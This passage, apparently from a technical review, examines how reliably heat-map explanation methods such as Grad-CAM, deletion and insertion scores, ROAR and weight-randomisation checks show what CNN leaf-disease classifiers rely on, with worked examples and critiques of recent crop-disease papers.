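| Guided backpropagation | More of the lesions, still with a noisy background |
| DeepLIFT | About the same as guided backpropagation, or slightly better |
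| Grad-CAM, last layer | Most of the leaf |
| Grad-CAM, early layers | The lesions |
| Explanation map, first layer | Nothing meaningful |
| Explanation map, somewhat later layers | The lesions |

Grad-CAM and the explanation map gave the best results, but only after a search through the layers. The network, InceptionV3, has five convolutional layers followed by eleven larger blocks. Grad-CAM gave useful maps from the second convolutional layer to the first block. The explanation map failed at the first layer, where Ghosal and colleagues had used it successfully. Toda and Okura suspect that the training pictures were part of the reason. Ghosal and colleagues had cut the leaves out of their backgrounds, whereas the PlantVillage network seemed to respond to the background first and the lesions a few layers later.

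They advise users to make a map at every layer and pick the most suitable one. This is fine for finding lesions, but it is circular as evidence that the network used them. With sixteen layers and blocks to choose from, at least one map is likely to follow the spots on the leaf.

Heat maps from early layers are likely to fit the symptoms best anyway, because the filters in those layers respond to simple colours and edges, and a brown spot on green tissue is a strong colour change. Network B, the hypothetical classifier that responds to grey paper, could have such filters too, without using their output to pick a label. Grad-CAM weights each early feature map by its gradient, so these maps contain some information about the label. But the last-layer map, the only one that provably matches the class score, covered most of the leaf.

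Choosing the layer without looking at the lesions would be less circular. For example, one could cover the bright areas in each layer's heat map, pick the layer where this changes the score most, and only then check whether its bright areas match the symptoms.

### What removing the deep layers showed

Toda and Okura had one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on how a map looks. Grad-CAM's bright area stayed in the same place through the later blocks, so they suspected that those blocks added little. They removed the last five of the network's eleven blocks, attached a new output layer and retrained it. The shortened network's accuracy was 97.14%, compared with 97.15% for the full network, a difference of about one picture in a test set of nearly 11,000. It had 5.2 million parameters instead of 21.9 million.

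This strong efficiency result shows that the features available after the sixth block are enough to label PlantVillage pictures, so it would be wrong to dismiss a map from the middle of the network just because later layers exist.

This test only partly answers the circularity problem. The maps that fitted the lesions best came from the first block or earlier, and removing each further block lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If that trend continued, a network cut off after the first block would be roughly five points less accurate, so the layers with the most lesion-like maps probably don't contain everything the full network used. The retrained output layer also shows what information was available, which may differ from what the original network relied on. That information could also come from the grey paper in the background rather than the lesions, because a shortened network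 could use the background just as well as the full one.

Toda and Okura's maps of misclassified leaves, which tended to mark backgrounds and leaf outlines, have a similar weakness. Toda and Okura made these maps with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM at the first block. Guided backpropagation had also given noisy backgrounds on correctly classified leaves, so its background marks are weak evidence about the errors. The Grad-CAM maps are more suggestive because Grad-CAM at the same layer had highlighted lesions on the three leaves of the main comparison, but three leaves are too few for a reliable contrast. Finding out whether the background caused the errors would require measuring its share of the map on many correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, or retraining the network without backgrounds.

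### A pathologist looks at soybean maps

Nagasubramanian and colleagues brought in a specialist in 2020. Their 16,573 photographs of soybean leaflets, taken under controlled conditions, fell into nine classes, one for healthy leaflets and eight for different kinds of stress, including bacterial and fungal diseases, herbicide injury and nutrient deficiencies. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on 90% of the photographs, and it labelled 95.05% of the rest correctly.

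They then made heat maps with popular gradient and relevance methods and showed them to a trained plant pathologist. A map counted as good if the pixels it marked showed cues the pathologist considered important.

The maps were good for "a large fraction" of the correctly labelled pictures, though the paper gives no exact figure. They did best on diseases with small, separate marks, such as Septoria brown spot, frogeye leaf spot and bacterial pustule. They did worse on iron deficiency chlorosis, which yellows much of the leaf, and marked only part of the yellow area or the edge of the leaf where the colour changes.

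A partial map may still be faithful. If a third of the yellow area is enough to identify the deficiency, the network does not need the rest. Occlusion misses lesions on a leaf with twenty of them for the same reason, because the lesions left uncovered are enough for the diagnosis. Such a map still scores poorly when compared with everything a pathologist would point to.

Some wrong labels also had good maps. When the network confused bacterial blight with bacterial pustule, its most common mistake, the maps could still closely match the infected spots. It mislabelled 15.79% of the test pictures of one of these diseases as the other, and 8.38% the other way round. Even experts find the two diseases hard to tell apart. A grower who trusted only labels with good-looking maps would accept some of these errors and reject some correct diagnoses of iron deficiency because their maps were poor.

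Nagasubramanian and colleagues also drew ten pictures at random from each class and looked for maps that suggested false cues. They found six among the 90, five from frogeye leaf spot and one from potassium deficiency. Half of the sampled frogeye pictures were therefore suspect, even though frogeye was one of the diseases whose maps had matched the pathologist's cues well. With only ten pictures, the true share in that class could plausibly be anything from a quarter to three quarters.

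The count assumes that the maps correctly show what the network relied on. If a map marks healthy tissue, the network may have used that tissue, or the method may have marked the wrong place. Agreement among several methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are related and two of them are equivalent in this kind of network. Nagasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods rest on first-order approximations of the network and could fail where it is strongly nonlinear. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses for further tests, which is about as much as this kind of review can support.

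### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Papers on new leaf classifiers still often include a handful of example heat maps. Zidan, Imran and colleagues (2026), in *PlantaNet and PlantaNetLite*, trained two small CNNs on 51 classes from 12 crops. The larger one labelled 99.66% of 20,506 test pictures correctly. For the heat maps, they chose one correctly classified picture per class, and the paper's figure shows two diseases, apple black rot and tomato leaf mold. They conclude that the networks often focus on relevant symptoms, but leave measuring this outside the scope of the study.

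One picture per class is a very small sample. Suppose a network relies on a false cue in 10% of the pictures of some disease. One random picture has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes 29 pictures to raise that chance to 95%. Even in the frogeye class, where half of the sampled maps looked suspect, one picture would have had only about a 50% chance of revealing the problem.

Using only correctly labelled pictures also leaves out information. At 99.66% accuracy, the network mislabelled about 70 test pictures, and those are the ones a developer would most want to understand.

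Ray, Rajkumar and colleagues (2026) make similar use of the maps in *XMACNet*, a study of chili leaves. They present Grad-CAM++ and SHAP as helping to validate that their network attends to discoloration and spots.

Roy, Khan and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *TomaNet-6H*. Their tomato classifier reached 97.42% on PlantVillage pictures, and its Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted dead tissue, yellow margins and stippling. They warn that this match is a diagnostic aid and doesn't prove the explanation correct. They write that a proper evaluation would compare the maps with lesion masks drawn by plant pathologists, or change the picture and measure the effect. They did neither, so their abstract's statement that the network predominantly focuses on symptoms relies on the same kind of match that they say is not proof.

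It is hard to estimate how common this is. *FedXCrop* (Saini, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 427 studies published between 2020 and 2024, but that review (Fayyaz and colleagues, 2025, in *Computers in Biology and Medicine*) covers Grad-CAM in general, including medical imaging. The 427 studies are evidence that Grad-CAM is popular, but they don't show how many studies applied it to leaves or how many of those tested their maps. According to *FedXCrop*, the review also cautions that Grad-CAM maps are not always a reliable guide to a network's decision, and that networks may respond to the background when the training pictures vary too little.

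Their own summary of the leaf literature is that most studies of explanations rely on qualitative inspection.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can replace the glance with a number if they have a lesion mask. The most common number is intersection over union (IoU). It needs a threshold that divides the heat map into hot and cold pixels, and then compares the hot area with the mask:

IoU = pixels in both the hot area and the mask / pixels in at least one of them

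An IoU of 1 means that the two areas coincide exactly, and 0 means that they don't touch.

The IoU scale is misleading for leaf disease because lesions can be much smaller than the cells of the map. A round lesion 12 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 photograph covers π × 6² ≈ 113 pixels, while one cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Even the best possible map, with one hot cell that contains the whole lesion, would have an IoU of only 113 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11. Someone who expects good explanations to score above 0.5 would reject it.

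Software usually smooths the map as it enlarges it, and then the threshold matters a great deal. Suppose that the same cell has the value 1 and its neighbours 0, and the software interpolates linearly in both directions:

| What counts as hot | Hot area in pixels | IoU, lesion in the middle of the cell | IoU, lesion 10 pixels to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cell, without smoothing | 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
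| Above 25% of the peak | 1,652 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Above 50% of the peak | 628 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Above 80% of the peak | 88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The same heat map of the same leaf can have an IoU of 0.07 or 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is not part of the network. At a high threshold, a good score depends on luck, because the map doesn't show where in a cell the lesion lies. An IoU is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the threshold and the size of the map's cells, and comparing methods with different resolutions is unfair to the coarser one.

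The measure also gives low scores to some faithful maps. If a leaf has twenty equal lesions and the network used only one, a perfect map of that lesion scores 0.05. By contrast, when a disease discolours the whole leaf, a vague blob in the middle of the picture can score well.

*Leveraging Lesion Segmentation Masks to Validate CNN Focus in Apple Disease Classification* (2025), a preprint, demonstrates the IoU procedure with Grad-CAM and hand-drawn lesion masks. It gives results for two leaves. The network labelled both as black rot, although one was healthy and the other had apple scab. The healthy leaf necessarily scored 0 because it had no lesion for the heat map to overlap. The scab leaf scored 0.31.

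The network in this demonstration was trained on a general collection of photographs and not fine-tuned on apple diseases. It still scored nearly three times as much as the perfectly placed cell above. Two leaves can't establish much, but the second shows that a network can produce a moderate overlap with the lesions without being trained on the disease or even getting the label right.

### The pointing game and the share of the map

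The pointing game needs no threshold. It measures how often, over many pictures, the highest pixel of the map falls inside the mask. Coarse maps are at a disadvantage here too, because the peak of a smoothed map sits at the centre of its cell, and a 12-pixel lesion that lies somewhere inside the cell covers that centre only about 28% of the time. A Grad-CAM map that always peaked in the right cell would therefore miss most solitary lesions of that size.

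A third measure is the share of the attribution that falls on the lesions, which is the sum of the values inside the mask divided by the total for the whole map. For both this share and the pointing game, the chance level is the fraction of the picture that the mask covers. If lesions cover 16% of the picture, a map that highlights no particular area scores 16%.

Saini and colleagues applied both measures to PlantVillage. Their main subject is federated learning, in which several farms train one network together without sharing their pictures, but they also trained an ordinary network for comparison. Its accuracy was 99.38%. They drew ten test pictures per class, 380 in total, and got these results for the ordinary network:

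| | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the leaf | 78% | 70% | 60% |
| Peak on the leaf | 96% | 82% | 60% |
| Share of the map on lesions | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| Peak on lesions | 32% | 62% | 16% |

The heat maps mostly highlight the leaf. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PlantVillage leaves are usually in the middle of the picture, so a map that always highlighted the middle would nearly always highlight the leaf.

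The maps highlight lesions only slightly more than chance would, and part of that small advantage comes from highlighting the leaf as a whole. Lesions cover about 26% of the leaf area, so a Grad-CAM map that put 78% of its total on the leaf and spread it evenly there would put about 20% on lesions. The measured share was 22%, though this comparison is rough because the leaf figures include healthy leaves. The Grad-CAM maps therefore suggest that the network responds to the leaf but give little evidence that it responds to particular spots.

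SmoothGrad's peak hit a lesion in 62% of the pictures, far above any of these baselines. Saini and colleagues advise against taking this at face value. When they randomized the weights in the network's last layers, SmoothGrad's maps stayed much the same. Lesions have strong contrast, and a method that follows contrast will find them whatever the network has learned.

Some of the poor agreement may be due to errors in the masks. PlantVillage comes without lesion outlines, so Saini and colleagues derived them from colour. They measured the range of hues in 200 pictures of healthy leaves and labelled any leaf pixel outside that range as lesion. This works well for distinct spots such as those of potato early blight, but it missed dark dead tissue on tomato leaves with late blight and found no lesion in 6 of 10 leaves with tomato mosaic virus. On leaves from orange trees with citrus greening,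 which changes the colour of the whole leaf, the typical mask covered 40% of the picture.

Low scores can also come from the shape of the leaf. Of the six pictures with the least attribution on the leaf for one of the federated networks, five showed small or narrow leaves, including three healthy peach leaves. The coarse Grad-CAM cells extended past the leaf edges. A developer who saw only the score might have searched for a false cue in the background.

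Unlike many authors, Saini and colleagues chose their example pictures before they calculated any maps. They note that the examples look plausible, and that the limits of both methods appeared only in the measurements.

### When methods and experts disagree

The choice among attribution methods would hardly matter if they marked the same areas. Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, tested whether they do on two sets of plant images. One contains microscope pictures of wood fibres from nine hardwood species, and the other contains drone photographs of winter wheat and rye under seven fertiliser treatments. Neither set shows leaf disease, but the classes, like those in leaf-disease images, differ in fine details rather than in the kind of object.

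They trained a modern CNN, ConvNeXt, on each set and made maps with five methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM++ that averages over noisy copies of the picture, and Score-CAM, which uses changes in the network's confidence instead of gradients. For each picture, they then calculated the correlation between the pixel values of every pair of maps. A correlation of 1 means the values in the two maps rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

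The average correlation was 0.17 for the wood pictures and 0.10 for the fertiliser pictures. On the wood pictures, the highest correlation was between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which both use the last feature maps, but even that was barely above 0.4. Because the maps differ so much, a researcher with five of them for one picture has a good chance of finding one that looks convincing.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the methods are wrong, because they calculate different things. But papers tend to describe any such map as the area the network looked at, and that description can't be true of both maps if they are unrelated.

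Nieradzik and colleagues also compared the heat maps for the wood pictures with the marks of wood anatomists, who outlined the key features in 270 pictures. These pictures were selected because the features were easy to see, so agreement should have been at its best. The closest method, plain gradients, had a correlation with the experts' marks of less than 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that one map accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, not that the two overlap by 30%.

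Low resolution explains part of the weak correlation for the coarse methods. The perfectly placed Grad-CAM cell in the example above has a correlation of only 0.33 with its lesion. Resolution doesn't explain the weak correlation for plain gradients, which give a value for every pixel, but their maps were very noisy. The ranking also depended on the measure. By a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, Grad-CAM came closest to the experts.

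Nieradzik and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor match. The network may have learned features that the anatomists don't use, or the maps may fail to show what it learned. Their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers reported that this kind of network identifies the species about as well as human experts, so it must have learned some usable features.

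They also made maps for wrong classes, a simple check that leaf studies could copy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad marked nearly the same pixels whether the map was for the correct species or a wrong one. A map like that may show where the plant is, but it can't explain why the network preferred one label. Grad-CAM marked different areas for different classes. In a drone picture of fertilised plants, its map for the correct treatment highlighted the plants, and its map for "unfertilised" highlighted mostly soil. An agronomist would have to decide whether the soil is a false cue, because bare soil between thin plants could be a valid sign of poor growth.

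### What agreement with an expert can show

The value of a good match depends on how often the map would land on the lesions if the network had ignored them. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a classifier works like Network A, which uses the lesion, or like Network B, which uses the paper. For Network A, the map lands on the lesion 90% of the time. If the method is faithful and does so only 10% of the time for Network B, a match raises the probability of Network A from 50% to 90%:

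0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the method highlights high-contrast areas and lands on the lesion 60% of the time even for Network B, the same match raises the probability only to 60%. The two maps could look identical, so neither closer inspection nor more pictures of the same kind would show how often the method lands on the lesion for Network B. Measuring that rate requires networks or pictures for which somebody knows what the network used.

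A match with a lesion mask also gives little information about which disease is present. The mask outlines all the damaged tissue, not the details that distinguish one disease from another, so the soybean network could confuse blight and pustule and still have good maps. Masks of the diagnostic details, such as rings or dark margins, would be a stricter test, but the 7 × 7-cell map could not resolve them.

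Only someone who knows the disease can judge whether the area a network relies on is evidence for it, and therefore whether the reason for the diagnosis is sound. A separate test has to establish first that the network does rely on that area. If the heat map is unfaithful, the expert will be assessing an area that the network didn't rely on.

People still find a match between heat maps and expert judgment persuasive. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts and Grad-CAM agreed strongly on the relevant region in 74.7% of cases, and in 86.7% of evaluations the experts reported more trust after seeing the explanations. The paper treats this agreement as a sign of plausibility and says that the agreement cannot show whether the maps reflect the network's decision process.

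Mismatches are often more useful than matches if somebody follows them up. A bright area on healthy tissue could be a false cue, an error in the heat-map method or an early symptom that the expert missed, and each of these can be tested. For the five suspect frogeye pictures, a developer could cover the areas that the maps marked and run the network again. If the class score hardly changed, the error would more likely be in the maps. If the score fell sharply, the next step would be to ask a pathologist what was in those areas and ask the photographer how the pictures were taken.

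## Testing heat maps by altering the image or the network

Two standard tests check a heat map by altering the image or the network. The first removes from the image the parts of the leaf that the map marks as supporting a diagnosis, which should lower the diagnosis's probability if the map is correct. The second erases the network's learned weights, which should change the map if it depends on what the network learned. Neither test requires a pathologist or a lesion mask, so a developer can run both on thousands of pictures, but the results are harder to interpret than they look.

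### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) thought human outlines were the wrong standard for judging heat maps, so *RISE* proposed two scores, deletion and insertion. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that marks the grass is correct even though no person would outline it.

To calculate the deletion score:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the heat map.
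2. Replace the highest-ranked few with a filler, such as black.
3. Run the network again and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

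Suppose a photograph of a leaf with early blight consists of five equal areas, and a network gives early blight a probability of 0.95 on the whole picture and 0.05 when filler covers everything. The ringed spots add 0.50 to the probability, the yellow tissue around them 0.30, some small specks 0.10, and the healthy tissue and the paper nothing. The heat map ranks the areas in that order, and the random rows give the average over all possible orders.

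| Areas removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, map's order | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

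Each step covers a fifth of the picture, so the area under the curve is 0.2 times the sum of the six values, with the first and last halved. Deletion in the map's order gives 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.24.

The score of 0.24 is good only because a random order scores 0.50. If a network's confidence dropped sharply at the slightest damage, a random order might score 0.10, and 0.24 would be much worse than random.

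Average drop, a third score, comes from Chattopadhay and colleagues' work on Grad-CAM++. It multiplies the photograph by the heat map, so that areas with low values go dark, and compares the probability before (y) and after (o):

average drop = average over all pictures of max(0, y − o) / y × 100%

Average drop measures the average percentage by which the network's probability for its diagnosis falls when each photograph is multiplied by its heat map, which keeps the marked areas and dims the rest. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.57, the drop is 40%. Lower is better, since the marked areas should be enough for the diagnosis. A second score counts how often the probability rises. Average drop tends to reward broad maps, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect 0%.

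*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps that pick out the important areas sharply, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring back more of the secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because the first altered pictures it produces are still close to the real photograph.

### What to put in the holes

The filler should contain no information, but any filler will look like something to the network. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred patch.

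Black filler can resemble dead leaf tissue, so deleting healthy areas might raise the predicted probability of a disease with dark lesions. Grey filler can resemble the paper that Network B responds to. Blurring removes the rings of an early blight spot but barely changes a leaf that is yellow all over, so a correct map of a nutrient deficiency could get a poor score. Nieradzik and colleagues show that the same maps get different insertion scores when the test starts from a blurred image than when it starts from a black one.

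A deeper problem is that a leaf image with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their network labelled 76.68% of the intact pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because the damage was unfamiliar.

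A steep deletion curve can have the same cause. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the worst possible ranking looked decent.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The proposed remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the heat map's top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, then trains five new networks from scratch at each level. The more accuracy falls, the better the map. On the artificial data, ROAR revealed the worst ranking, because accuracy held until removal reached 75% and began to include the informative features.

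On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. They also did no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two of its variants did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future work.

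Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar damage but changes what the test measures. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR scores a series of new networks, so it mostly shows how well a method finds the informative features of the dataset. For leaf pictures, these could differ greatly from the features the original network uses. Suppose Network A uses only the lesions, a perfect map marks exactly those, and every early blight picture also has grey paper behind the leaf. When ROAR removes the lesions, the new networks learn to use the grey paper instead, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map gets a terrible score.

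Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone. If a false cue covers the whole background, the fall might come only near the end of the removal process. Also, if the filler covers exactly the lesions, a new network could learn to tell diseases apart by the shape of the filled areas.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth heat maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, where Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing the paper's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. Grad-CAM maps of leaves are very smooth, so a fair comparison would need an equally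 smooth random map.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the picture. They made a heat map with a trained network, replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers and made the map again. Then they randomised the layer below as well, and continued down to the first layer. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not explain what it had learned.

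They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a third version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Their maps showed no real change however many layers were randomized. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, although the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals on the structural similarity index (SSIM) as those of the two failing methods. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the pixel values were scrambled almost at once, but the shape of the bird in the example picture stayed visible through several stages of randomization, so a person looking at absolute values could easily have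 missed the change.

A simple edge detector produced pictures much like the guided backpropagation maps. Lesions have strong edges, so this is another reason to distrust Toda and Okura's guided backpropagation maps of misclassified leaves.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two objections to ranking methods by this test. First, random noise does very well in it. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, and one of its factors is:

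(2 × covariance of the patches + C) / (variance of one + variance of the other + C)

C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method can therefore improve its result by being noisier, and plain gradients are very noisy.

Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain stretch of background, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, random or not, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomising. Binder and colleagues found that in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated. A faithful map should then stay partly the same.

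They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy. The tests can therefore rank the same methods in opposite ways:

| Method | Randomised weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Covering parts of the picture (Binder and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
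| Plain gradient | Map changes | Worse | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines stay | Worse | No better than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Better | No better than random |

Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. Their point about the lower layers is not a defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after those layers were randomised. Failing the test under complete randomisation is still a good reason to reject a method, though passing it is only weak evidence that the method works.

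Earlier critics cited by Binder and colleagues found that the test's outcome also depends on the network and the task. Leaf results fit this finding, since SmoothGrad maps hardly changed when Saini and colleagues randomised the last layers of their PlantVillage network, but changed a lot in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels. Developers therefore have to repeat the test on their own classifier.

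### AgroVisNet

One leaf-disease study ran most of these tests and included a random control. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a very small CNN on 12,432 photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd from Bangladesh. The photographs have controlled lighting and a uniform background. The network labelled 99.52% of 1,870 test pictures correctly, and its Grad-CAM maps peaked on the leaf in all eight published examples. Mandal and colleagues then scored the maps:

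| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 41.5% | 61.6% | no value |
| Pictures where confidence rose | 0.5% | 0% | no value |
| Number of pictures | 200 | 200 | 50 |

Both methods did clearly worse than the random-pixel control on deletion and slightly better than it on insertion. Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion and average drop are the more informative scores here, and that the maps beat the control on both.

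The average drop can't support that, because the control has no value for it. It only shows that Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++, and Grad-CAM also made broader maps, which score better on this measure. The small differences between the two methods on deletion and insertion also match the breadth of their maps, with Grad-CAM++'s compact maps ahead on deletion and Grad-CAM's broader ones ahead on insertion.

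The insertion result is weak too. The control already scores 0.902, so the maps could gain at most 0.098, and they gain 0.030 and 0.023. The control probably scores so high because the network tolerates blur well. Its accuracy stayed above 90% through four of five levels of increasing blur, so it may already label the blurred starting picture correctly. The control also covers only 50 pictures. If insertion scores vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gains are 1.9 and 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

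Mandal and colleagues attribute the poor deletion scores to the photographs. The leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of diseased texture behind. This is plausible, and it would explain why the probability falls slowly when areas are removed in the map's order, but not why it falls faster in a random order. In the five-area example, if every area contributes the same amount, every order scores 0.50 and the map ties with the control. If any one of three diseased areas is enough to keep the probability at 0.95, the correct order scores 0.50 and a random one 0.77, so the map still does better than the control.

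The pattern of the holes is probably the missing part of the explanation. A heat map removes pixels in blobs, whereas a random order presumably removes scattered single pixels. AgroVisNet's first layer uses filters of 5 × 5 pixels. When a random tenth of the pixels is removed, only 0.9²⁵ ≈ 7% of patches that size remain intact, and when a fifth is removed, only 0.4% do. A compact hole of the same size leaves about four-fifths of them intact. The network is also very sensitive to speckle. Added noise cut its accuracy to 67% at the third of five levels and to 20% at the fifth. The random order may therefore have done better by making the whole picture noisy, without finding any important pixels.

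The filler probably made this worse. The paper describes a blurred baseline for both tests, but the control's scores are hard to reconcile with that. In a random order, deletion and insertion pass through the same mixtures of original and filler, so with a single filler the areas under their curves should be equal on average, as in the worked example. The control scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion. The most likely reason is that deletion used a constant colour, which creates much harsher speckle than blur.

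The maps may also be wrong. AgroVisNet combines averages with maximum values and passes them through three layers of weights, so the proof that Grad-CAM matches the class score doesn't apply to it.

A few experiments could separate these explanations:

- **A control with the same grain.** Grad-CAM's values come from a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so the control should remove whole cells in random order, or use the map of a different leaf. If the real map now wins, the speckle was to blame. If it still loses, the map is probably unfaithful.
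- **Scores for each disease.** If spread-out evidence is the reason, deletion should work better for radish scab, which is local, than for nutrient deficiency, which affects much of the leaf.
- **Smaller leaves.** Mandal and colleagues could shrink each leaf on its uniform background. A leaf that no longer fills the frame should give better deletion scores.
- **Parts of leaves.** If the evidence really is everywhere, the network should name the disease from most quarters of a leaf.

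They could also run ROAR. Training the network took them 57 to 99 minutes, so testing two heat-map methods and a random control at five levels, with five repeats each, would take three to five days on the same hardware.

The explanation weakens the paper's main claim about its maps, that predictions rest on lesion-bearing regions, because the more evenly the evidence is spread over the leaf, the less the network depends on particular lesions. Mandal and colleagues have not yet compared the maps with lesion masks, but they list this as work still to be done.

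The randomisation test replaced the weights of the final layers with random values, and the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. This rules out the possibility that the maps merely trace edges in the image. But the test was easy to pass, because Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, and the randomisation scrambled both the feature maps and their weights.

### How common such tests are

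Nobody seems to have counted how many leaf-disease papers report these scores. The other recent example, *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026), compared seven methods on four collections of leaf pictures. Its method merges Grad-CAM with Score-CAM and had the best results on most scores. On PlantVillage, with a ResNet-50 network, it scored 0.44 for deletion and 0.97 for insertion, against 0.66 and 0.97 for Grad-CAM.

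The Fusion-CAM tables have no random control, so readers can't tell whether a deletion score of 0.66 is better than chance. The method's design also partly explains its favourable average drop. Fusion-CAM weights the two maps it combines by how highly the network still scores the class when each map is used to mask the image, which is nearly what average drop measures.

The results also depend heavily on the network. Grad-CAM's average drop on PlantVillage was 26% with ResNet-50, 41% with MobileNet and 77% with VGG16. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise found that such methods were not consistently faithful across networks and settings. Developers therefore can't choose a method because it scored well on a different classifier.

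Other papers from 2026 rely on inspecting the maps by eye. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a correctly classified image and explicitly presents the result as an illustration, not a measurement. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) interprets diffuse maps of misclassified leaves as a sign of insufficient evidence.

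In *Explainable AI for Precise Leaf Disease Diagnosis*, Balanageshwara, Kumara and colleagues (2026) had experts compare four methods, and Grad-CAM++ came out as the most consistent. However, the classifier's AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A faithful map of such a network would show almost no evidence of disease, so a coherent picture of the symptoms is a reason for suspicion. Deletion and insertion scores still seem rare in work on leaves, and scores with a random control seem even rarer.

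### A good score for a bad reason

The scores in these tests don't depend on what the areas of a picture contain. If the ringed spots and the grey paper in the five-area example swapped contributions, so that the network drew 0.50 of its probability from the paper, a map that ranked the paper first would still score 0.24 for deletion and 0.76 for insertion. It would also pass the randomisation test, because the network learned to rely on the paper and would stop doing so if its weights were randomised.

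Petsiuk and colleagues intended their scores to reward a map for showing what the network used. In their example, a map that marks the road under a car deserves credit if the network used the road. A grower who took such scores as proof of a reliable diagnosis would be trusting a network that bases its diagnosis on the paper behind the leaf.

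## What classifiers can read from backgrounds and picture-taking conditions

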